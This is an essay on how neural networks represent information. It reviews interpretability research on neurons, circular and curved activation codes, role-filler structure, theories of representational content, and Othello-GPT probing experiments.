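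Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs to estimate how much each unit contributes to the preference for the correct verb. They kept the units with the largest contributions, fixed the others at their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. They also checked whether the preference disappeared when they fixed only the selected units.

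Circuits made of neurons inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP outputs. With an improved method for estimating contributions, about 200 of the model's over 450,000 such neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. Autoencoder directions did no better, so earlier comparisons had favoured them partly because they were compared with the wrong set of units.

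Arora and colleagues then asked a chat-trained version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out by hand 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state, as one would expect if the group stands for Texas. But changing the group they had labelled "state" did not alter the model's top answer. Because they chose neurons that were easy to describe, the results show that some neurons play roles with intelligible names, but not how many do.

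*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study by Shone and Dunlap that Anthropic published, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier studies mostly examined which inputs activate it. Shone and Dunlap tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

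One of their neurons shows why the two approaches can disagree. It is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name John. The neuron therefore looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, although in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". The low figure needs careful reading, because "at once" does not rule out a neuron that contributes one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another, for instance depending on whether its activation is positive or negative.

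Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, goes further, arguing that the original evidence for superposition was mistaken. A famous circuit in InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination, and the disorder in the last layer came from ordinary faults in the architecture. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with newer design elements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

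Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

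This explanation of how such mixtures arise is attractive, but the neuron still gives later layers one number for several different inputs. If the neuron's history makes these inputs a natural group, the neuron may have a single content that is hard to put into words. Otherwise its content is a disjunction like the ones that troubled Shea, though with better-connected parts. As Cammarata acknowledges, the percentages also depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the analyst to ignore it.

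In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A second language model, given a written description of a neuron, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage.

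That last test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. A description like "mentions of Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to all of the Rocky Mountains. Simulating the neuron's activations token by token was harder. Replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

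*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) also challenges the result about weak activations. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token because the largest model has so many more neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

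The large number of active neurons doesn't undermine the 90% figure, because each neuron can still be easy to interpret when many are active. But it does reduce the chance that one could explain a whole prediction by listing the neurons behind it. Together, the studies make a good case that many neurons inside MLP blocks are vehicles, and that the field's earlier pessimism came partly from poor tools and odd models.

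Directions are still needed, though, because once a neuron has added its vector to the stream, later layers have access only to the sum. More than 14,000 vectors can't all be at right angles to each other in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so some overlap in the stream is unavoidable even if every neuron inside the block has a single function. The vehicle for the same content might be a neuron while the MLP is computing and a direction once the result is in the stream.

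### Circles

Some contents, such as the day of the week, are cyclic, and a single line cannot capture a cycle. Engels and colleagues looked for representations that need more than one dimension. To avoid counting every pair of directions, they required a two-dimensional representation to be irreducible, meaning that it neither splits into two independent parts, as latitude and longitude roughly do, nor mixes alternatives that are never active together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog.

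Suppose a model places the seven days evenly on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first number is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't identify the day by itself. The two numbers also aren't independent, since the second must be 0 when the first is 1. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. The model could add two days by rotating any of these points two sevenths of the way around the circle, about 103 degrees.

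An autoencoder learns individual directions, so it will not produce a circle as a single item. Rebuilding points on a circle from two fixed axes would usually require using both at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so the autoencoder tends to learn many similar directions spread around the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the learned directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The GPT-2 circles were all in the right order. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while these models did arithmetic with days and months, and concluded that the circles were the basic units of the computation.

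This counts against the claim that all representations are one-dimensional, but not against the claim that activation vectors are sums of simpler parts, since a circle can be one of the parts. In a note on what "linear" should mean, researchers at Anthropic call the behaviour under addition and scaling a much deeper property than one-dimensionality. They expect most interpretability work to adapt with little change if some of the parts turn out to have several dimensions.

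It is less clear that the whole circle is the vehicle. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases for early and late times of day move a weekday's point towards the neighbouring day, as if the arc between Monday and Tuesday stood for the hours between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on three models in *Spokes, not a Ring*, which gives its main results for Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times and all seven days. Clock time shifted the points along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the points about as much as clock times did. Of the variation with clock time, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the circle.

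They also moved the activation vector partway to the next day and let the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving the vector the same distance along a direction outside the plane that separates early from late times changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model has a vehicle for time of day outside the plane.

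Gupta and colleagues then moved a vector at constant speed around the full circle in an early layer. The later layers changed little when the vector was near one of the seven days and rapidly when it was between days. Part of this effect came from the weekday names among the possible next words, but a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those names. In ordinary web text, the points also clustered around the seven days, with almost none on the arcs between them.

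The vehicles therefore seem to be seven separate states, which is much closer to Shea's clusters than to a continuous ring. Their circular order can still matter, because a model that adds two days to Monday to get Wednesday needs the seven states in the right order, though it doesn't need to use the space between them.

### A curve that counts characters

Other quantities do fill in a curve more finely. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed maximum line width. The model has to start a new line when the next word will not fit. Its input includes neither an image of the page nor the length of each token, so it must compute the current line's length.

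Take a text with lines of 60 characters, in which the current line has reached 52. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the computation goes roughly as follows:

1. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The total, 52, corresponds to a point on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of activation space.
2. Attention heads "twist" the curve so that the model can compare the count with the width of the lines. The result is an estimate of the distance to the edge, which is 8 characters.
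3. The model arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a flat boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not.

The last step is easiest to see on a graph with the space left on the horizontal axis and the length of the next word on the vertical axis. The diagonal separates words that fit from words that don't. If the next word has 10 characters and there is room for only 8, it falls above the diagonal, so the model breaks the line.

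If a count is stored along a straight line, a weighted sum of activations can only rise or fall steadily with the count, so it can't single out counts near 52. On a curve it can, because a direction that points towards one stretch of the curve gives high readings there and lower ones on both sides. Gurnee and colleagues found families of autoencoder directions that divide the curve up in this way. They compare these directions to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular spot.

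Here, an analyst who listed the directions one by one could correctly describe each one, for example as "about 50 characters into the line", but would miss how they fit together. The twisting applies to the whole curve. Gurnee and colleagues supported their account with interventions, and they also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they call visual illusions. These would be hard to explain if the curve were only a pattern in the analysts' plots.

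### Codes that depend on size

Circles and curves still occupy a few dimensions of their own, where an analyst can isolate them. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues found a code that cannot be isolated this way. They trained small recurrent networks to memorise a sequence and repeat it. These networks read one item at a time and keep a single running activation vector. Some of them stored the items at different magnitudes, in layers the researchers compare to an onion.

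Decimal numbers work in a similar way. Suppose a network had to store the sequence 2, 1, 7 in a single unit. It could multiply the first item by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then add them up to get 2.17. To repeat the sequence, it reads off the leading digit, 2, subtracts it, multiplies the remainder by 10, and does the same for the next digit. No direction in the space stands for "the second item is 1", because the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 9, 1, 7 both have that property but are stored as 2.17 and 9.17, and many of the sequences stored between those values lack it.

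The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, learned only the onion solution. Networks with 128 or more units learned to keep each position in its own set of directions. The onion code may therefore be mainly a response to having few hidden units, and it comes from a simple task in an architecture that few large language models use. Still, it shows that a network can store and use information in a form that the usual interventions, which change activations along chosen directions, would miss.

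### Roles and fillers

A network also needs a way to distinguish sequences that contain the same items in different orders. If a model represented "the dog chased the cat" by adding one vector for the dog and one for the cat, it would get the same sum for "the cat chased the dog". Hurley warned against concluding that the brain must contain sentence-like symbols, and vectors can represent order without them.

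The method, which Paul Smolensky introduced for connectionist networks, is to combine each item, the filler, with a vector for its position, the role. One multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and adds up the resulting tables. Let dog be (3, 1) and cat (1, 2), and let the roles be (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give

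dog chases cat: 3 1 / 1 2

cat chases dog: 1 3 / 2 1

where the slash separates the two rows of each table. The tables differ, although the fillers are the same. To find the subject, one multiplies the table by the subject's role vector, which here just picks out the first column. In the first sentence this column is (3, 1), the dog.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real networks have this structure. They trained an encoder to approximate a network's activation vectors using only role and filler vectors combined in this way and then transformed by a matrix. When these approximations replaced the real vectors in small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six items, the networks still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time. For large language models, they approximated the vector at the full stop of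 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The approximations accounted for more than 60% of the variation in those vectors, and for more than 90% in models designed to summarise text as a vector.

The result for small networks is strong because the rest of the network could use the imitation almost perfectly. The figure for language models measures how closely the imitation matches the vectors, not how well the model could use it. Zhang and McCoy also chose the roles by hand and used sentences with a fixed pattern. If the filler vectors have enough dimensions, the same equation would fit a model that had an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object". A more telling test would be to have the encoder predict vectors for words in roles they never filled in its training data.

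The onion is an extreme case of this scheme. Its roles are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Because these are multiples of one another, no linear operation can separate the fillers, and the network has to remove them one at a time in order of size.

### Relations between vectors

Each candidate so far is located in a single activation vector. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that the relations between vectors in a transformer also carry content. Attention heads make this possible by comparing the vector at one position with the vector at another. A head transforms the two vectors, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The higher the sum, the more information the head takes from the other position.

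Suppose a head is processing "it" in a sentence about a dog and a bone. The transformed vector for "it" is (2, 1), that for "dog" is (2, 0) and that for "bone" is (0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of "it" and each noun and adding the results gives 4 for "dog" and 1 for "bone". Leaving out a scaling step, the head turns these sums into weights of about 95% and 5%, so it draws almost entirely on "dog". The link between "it" and the dog depends on the match between their vectors rather than on either vector alone.

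For Mallory, a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network uses it. In Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, the distances between hidden-layer points formed a consistent arrangement, but each network processed one colour sample at a time and never compared two points. By Mallory's standard, the arrangement had an analogue format, meaning that its structure mirrored a structure in the world, but the distances did not represent how similar the colours were. The same standard applies to the circle of weekdays. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that models can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the computation at hand.

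This makes attention more than a way to move information. Mallory contrasts it with older recurrent networks, which compress everything into one running vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. The relations between word vectors exist in both kinds of network, but only the transformer can exploit them.

### Weights

Activations last only while the network processes an input. A model processing a cake recipe probably has no activation representing that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet it will answer correctly if asked for the capital. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between beliefs a person is currently thinking about and beliefs the person merely has. Mallory accordingly distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from those of the activation vectors that pass through it.

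The contents stored in a layer's weights are hard to find because the weights form one large table that is used to process every input. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide this table into components that add up to the original weights. The analyst looks for components that are each simple, and of which the network needs only a few for any one input. To test whether the network needs a component, the analyst removes it and checks whether the output stays the same.

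The network that stored red, round and shiny in two units illustrates the idea. Its weights are three arrows, which it uses both to store and to read the properties. An analyst can write these weights as the sum of three components, one for each arrow. If the object is only red, the output stays at 1, 0, 0 when the components for round and shiny are removed. If the object is red and round, the network needs the components for both properties. In this network, each component corresponds to a direction that an autoencoder would find, but the analyst finds the component by identifying which weights the output depends on.

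That is an advantage over autoencoders, which describe activations but not what the network does with them. But the analyst still has to decide what counts as simple and how to weigh simplicity against the number of components. It is also unclear whether such a component is a vehicle at all. If one part of the weights turns the vector for Texas into the vector for Austin, it may store the fact that Austin is the capital, or it may equally be a rule that the network follows, in which case only the two vectors represent anything. Facts also don't seem to have neat locations. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons involved related concepts.

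### Several kinds of vehicle

Mallory concludes that one should stop looking for a single vehicle of representation in a network. Natural languages have words that refer to objects, sentences that can be true or false, and devices that mark questions and commands. Brains also seem to use more than one format. A transformer has some representations with no meaningful structure, such as the numbers it assigns to tokens, others whose arrangement mirrors something in the world, and others whose relations do some of the representing.

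Mallory limits candidate vehicles to forms that the network's operations can respond to. Without this limit, the search might be too easy, because an analyst who failed to find a content in one format could always try another. The non-linear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron can make a difference there. The matrices that read the residual stream respond to directions, and attention heads respond to how well two vectors match. The analyst should reject a proposed vehicle if no operation in the network can respond to its form, even if it shows a striking pattern when plotted.

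## What gives an internal state its content

Suppose an analyst has found a promising vehicle, a unit in an image classifier that later layers respond to. The unit is active for nearly every photograph of a dog, but also for photographs of teddy bears and fluffy slippers. Because the network receives only pixel values, some statistic of the pixels also predicts the unit's activity perfectly. The analyst still has to decide whether the unit represents dogs, fluffy things or that statistic.

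Tracing the causes of brain activity does little to settle its content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that a dog affects the brain by way of reflected light and an image on the retina, so brain activity that covaries with dogs also covaries with the light and the image. Mistakes are a further difficulty, because an account based on correlation can always count them as part of the content. If a brain area responds to an outlet as if it were a face, for example, the area can be described as correctly signaling "face or outlet" every time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

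Philosophers have tried to single out one content for an internal state by looking at the information it carries, the function it has acquired, the structure it belongs to, or its role in the rest of the system.

### Information

According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, a signal carries information about a state of the world if it changes that state's probability. For example, given 1,000 photographs, a unit might be active for 90 of the 100 that show dogs, 40 of the 50 that show other fluffy things and 10 of the 850 that show neither.

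| Possible content | Probability beforehand | Probability when the unit is active |
|---|---|---|
| a dog | 10% | 64% |
| something fluffy, dogs included | 15% | 93% |
| the pixel statistic | 14% | 100% |

The philosopher Fred Dretske required a signal to raise the probability of its content to one. Only the pixel statistic, of these three candidates, meets that requirement. Brian Skyrms dropped it and counted every change in probability as part of the content, so for him the unit means everything in the table at once. The unit cannot be wrong about dogs on either view, just as it cannot be in the loose sense of "representation".

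A defender can reply that only some correlations count, such as those that held during training. If the training photographs included no slippers or teddy bears, the unit's response to a slipper might be an error. But this restriction doesn't favour dogs over fluffy things, because the dogs in the training photographs were fluffy too. It also doesn't rule out the pixel statistic, which predicts the unit's activity under all conditions.

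### Function

Ruth Millikan, and Dretske in later work, tied content to function instead. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts survived. Similarly, a state represents what it has acquired the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to. Training adjusted the classifier's weights so that its outputs would match labels, and people wrote the label "dog" because they saw dogs. On this view, the unit represents dogs, and its response to slippers is a mistake, however often it happens.

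Function does not always pick out one content, though. Millikan takes the frog's prey detector to represent food, because catching food kept frogs alive. Karen Neander takes it to represent something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to such things. Neander's approach would suggest that the dog unit represents a fluffy texture. The unit would then be working correctly when it responds to a slipper, and the mistake would come later, when the network outputs "dog".

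On Shea's account of task functions, an internal state gets its content from whichever of its relations to the world explain the system's success at its task. An outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour in the past, through natural selection, the survival of the individual or learning from feedback. In a summary of the view, Shea describes these states as interacting in internal processes "in the service of performing some task or function", and applies the account to deep neural networks as well as brains. A unit's content therefore depends on how the network uses it. If the dog unit feeds straight into the output "dog", its correlation with dogs explains why the classifier succeeds. But if a later layer combines it with units for snouts and tails, its correlation with fluffiness may be the better explanation. This seems right, because a part of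 a network need not have the same task as the whole.

The best-known objection to functional theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On these theories, Swampman's states would have no content, much as the accidental network lacked vehicles because nobody had trained it. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts that the states have no content at the moment of creation, but adds that they can acquire it once Swampman starts learning from feedback. The case matters less for networks than one might expect, because a copy of a trained network gets its weights from the original and arguably inherits the original's history, and nobody has ever produced a working language model by chance.

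A more practical problem is that two features can coincide in the training data. If every fluffy thing in the training set was a dog, a unit that detected fluffiness would have reduced the classifier's errors just as much as one that detected dogs. The labels did depend on dogs, since nobody would have labelled a slipper "dog", and that is a good reason to say that the network's task was to recognise dogs. But its training did not require it to distinguish dogs from other fluffy things.

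### Structure

A structural correspondence matches internal states to things in the world so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses the rat's hippocampus as its main example. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite one another. According to several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

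On this approach, the dog unit has no content by itself, because a single unit has no internal relations. One has to look at the whole layer. If photographs of dogs produce activation vectors in that layer close to those for wolves and far from those for cars, the position of the dog vectors relative to the others might give them their content.

Correspondences are very easy to find, which is a problem for using them to explain content. Shea imagines that a person's neurons differ slightly in colour. If the neurons were matched to nearby objects in the right way, their colour differences would mirror a relation among those objects, but nobody would say that the colours represent that relation. Williams adds that distances in a frog's activation space could happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy.

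Defenders answer that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this into two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing responds to the relation among the internal states.
- **Success relevance:** the system's success depends on how well that relation matches the one in the world.

The colours of neurons fail the causal sensitivity condition because nothing in the brain responds to them. The asteroids fail the success relevance condition because a frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids were somewhere else. Mallory's requirement that some operation use a relation between vectors amounts to causal sensitivity, so a relation could meet it and still lack success relevance.

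Landau and Keren raise a related objection to Huh and colleagues' 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which suggested that models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Huh and colleagues based it on their finding that larger models, even models of different kinds of data, arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways. Landau and Keren reply that similar arrangements don't establish what the states represent, which was also the problem with Laakso and Cottrell's test. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. After they controlled for this, much of the reported similarity disappeared, though some local similarity remained.

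### Role

The remaining approach determines a state's content from its effects. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes information, which depends on what causes a state, from use, which depends on what the state causes. To test the dog unit's use, an analyst would raise its activity by hand. If the classifier then tends to output "dog", this is evidence that the unit represents dogs. If "sheep" and "slipper" also become more likely, this is evidence that the unit represents fluffiness.

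The information an internal state carries and the way the system uses it can suggest different contents. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up that bridge. But as Chalmers notes, other bridges can also activate the direction, so the inputs suggest a broader content than the outputs do.

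Explaining a state's content by how it is used also has problems. A state that makes a language model write "dog" might represent dogs, the word "dog", or an instruction to write it. And if all of a state's effects count towards its content, states in two networks with slightly different connections will never have the same content, which is the holism that Shea wanted to avoid.

Many philosophers therefore combine information and use. Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception, but that use works better for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. *Situated Neural Representations* (Piccinini 2022) identifies the content of a neural representation with the representation's power to track a target and guide behaviour towards it. Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for testing representations in language models add that the state must be able to misrepresent. Other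 philosophers doubt that any such combination will settle on a single answer about what a state represents, and treat content as a convenient way to describe the mechanism.

A combined view at least narrows down what the dog unit represents. It rules out the pixel statistic, which predicts the unit's activity perfectly but doesn't explain why the classifier's answers are right. Whether dogs or fluffiness explains the correct answers depends on what the later layers do with the unit's activity, which an analyst can find out.

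### Models trained on text

A language model trained only on text has no contact with dogs, so it may seem that its states can only stand for words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for something close to this with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and an octopus taps the cable. It learns which signals usually follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't understand messages about coconuts.

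A model's states arguably carry some information about coconuts, since coconuts often cause people to write "coconut". Williams doubts that the states carry much, because people constantly write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary.

Accounts based on function can give different answers for different language models, because developers usually train these models in stages with different goals. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text, and training adjusts its weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual token. This doesn't reward truth directly, so if most writers get something wrong, pretraining favours the mistake. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, looking for helpful and honest ones. A separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams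 concludes that a model with only pretraining has the task of producing likely text, while a tuned model can have the task of giving correct answers.

To show the difference, Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A pretrained model that completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" still succeeds, because people keep writing that. A model whose task is to answer correctly fails by giving the same answer.

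A weakness of the argument about tuning is that raters can only reward what they believe. Raters who hadn't heard the news would prefer "Warsaw" as well, so one could equally say that tuning gives a model the task of satisfying raters. Williams could answer that raters' beliefs usually depend on the facts, which is fair for capital cities but less so for questions people often get wrong. The objection is weaker when a computer checks the result, for instance by running a program the model has written.

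A model whose only task is to predict text might still represent the real world to help it do so. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the actual capitals and then alter them. It could instead rely directly on which words tend to occur together. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours. This fits both explanations, since the way people use colour words may reflect how similar the colours are.

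Williams suggests an experiment to separate the explanations. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so the word statistics and the facts about capitals differ. Researchers could adjust a model's activation space to match either one more closely and see which change helps the model more with its task. Existing studies do only part of this:

- Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model. Adding the same vector to other countries often produced their capitals, or at least made them more likely, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. This is some evidence of causal sensitivity.
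- Chen and colleagues moved the activations for city names away from the position that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates. The models then got worse at naming the country. Williams points out that they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing the word statistics, and that they scored answers by truth although the models had only been pretrained.

Chalmers is more optimistic about text. He thinks language models can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world, and arguably inherit the meanings of words from the language they learn.

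### Othello-GPT

A board game makes it easier to know what there is to represent. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next one without being given any information about the board, colours or rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The network had not simply memorised the games, since a copy trained without any game that began on C5, one of the four possible opening squares, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

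They then trained a probe for each square of the board to predict from the activation vectors whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, did badly, but probes with an extra non-linear layer did very well. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. With the new labels, linear probes could decode almost the whole board.

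| Study | Probe | Labels | Error rate in the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | non-linear | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear | mine, theirs, empty | 0.4% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or theirs on White's turn, that is, if *m* and *t* are equal. Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* along two directions. A linear probe for "black" would need numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that *am* + *bt* + *c* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

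- black discs: *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which add up to 2*c* > 0;
- white discs: *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which add up to 2*c* < 0.

No value of *c* satisfies both. A non-linear probe can solve the problem by multiplying *m* by *t*, and a linear probe for "mine" only has to read *m*.

So the form of the vehicle depended on which content the analysts chose. An analyst who looks for "black" finds two separate regions of activation space, one for each player's turn, while one who looks for "mine" finds a direction. Nanda and colleagues called this a danger of "projecting our preconceptions", because black and white seem the obvious categories to anyone looking at a board.

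Both groups also tested whether the network uses these states. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position with the adjustment and 2.68 without it. For boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is especially convincing because the network can't have learned which moves usually follow such boards.

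Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding a direction to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

These interventions alone don't show that the content is "mine" rather than "black", since changing a disc's owner also changes its colour. The better argument comes from how the model uses the states to predict legal moves. The rules treat both colours alike, so whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that take information only from the current player's moves, or only from the opponent's. The states also carry information about colour, given whose turn it is, but ownership explains why the predictions succeed.

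The content with a linear code is not always the right one. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. Its activity is a non-linear code for distance but a linear code for distance squared, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

Later work supports the 2023 reading. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that about 80% of the board could be predicted from who placed a disc on each square and when, without working out which discs had changed colour. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so it gave no evidence that the network follows the captures. The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 99%, against 81% for the simpler method. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reported similar results for other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy across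 seven language models they trained on the game.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board state and then using it to find legal moves. This account can't be complete, since Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board state. This may be because nearly every empty square is legal by then.

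Many researchers describe the network in such results as having a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) provisionally defines this as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data. Taken literally, this definition is too weak, because the list of moves alone is also sufficient to reconstruct the board. The interventions make the Othello case persuasive, but they support a claim about representation, not about understanding. The AI researcher Andrew Ng connected the two, and *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) objects that the phrase "world model" does not justify the step from representation to understanding.

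### Properties, propositions and attitudes

"Mine" is a property, whereas "the disc on E6 is mine" is a proposition, which can be true or false. Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers need to find propositions, because knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. A model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

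Sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than propositions, and some of their directions may not correspond to concepts. Anthropic's researchers found a direction that is active when a model flatters the user, but a model could flatter people without having any concept of flattery. Probes can find propositions, as the Othello probes do, since each one concerns a particular square. But an analyst needs a new probe for each proposition, which is impractical outside small, artificial worlds.

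One way around this is to identify the parts of a proposition and how the network joins them. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a text, another to find countries, and a third to match the names with the countries. The probes' combined outputs can form propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy."

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for the same kind of structure in Othello-GPT. The linear probes use a separate direction for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, or 192 in all. They replaced these directions with one vector for each square and one for each state, combined in the way that Zhang and McCoy combined roles and fillers. The new probes also reached 99% accuracy, and interventions based on them left almost no errors. However, the new probes mostly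 used vectors of 52 or more dimensions for the squares, and with 64 dimensions such a probe could reproduce any set of linear probes for the board. The result is therefore only modest evidence that the network itself builds "E6 is mine" out of reusable parts.

Knowing which proposition a model represents doesn't tell us its attitude to that proposition. A model might represent that an earthquake will happen because it expects one or because it wants one. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes. Chalmers uses the example of a thermostat, which in a minimal sense represents both the current temperature and a target. Suppose the reading is 60 degrees and the target is 70, so the heating is on. Changing the reading to 75 by hand turns the heating off, but changing the target to 75 instead leaves it on. The content is 75 degrees in both cases, and only the difference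 in roles makes the reading work like a belief and the target like a desire.

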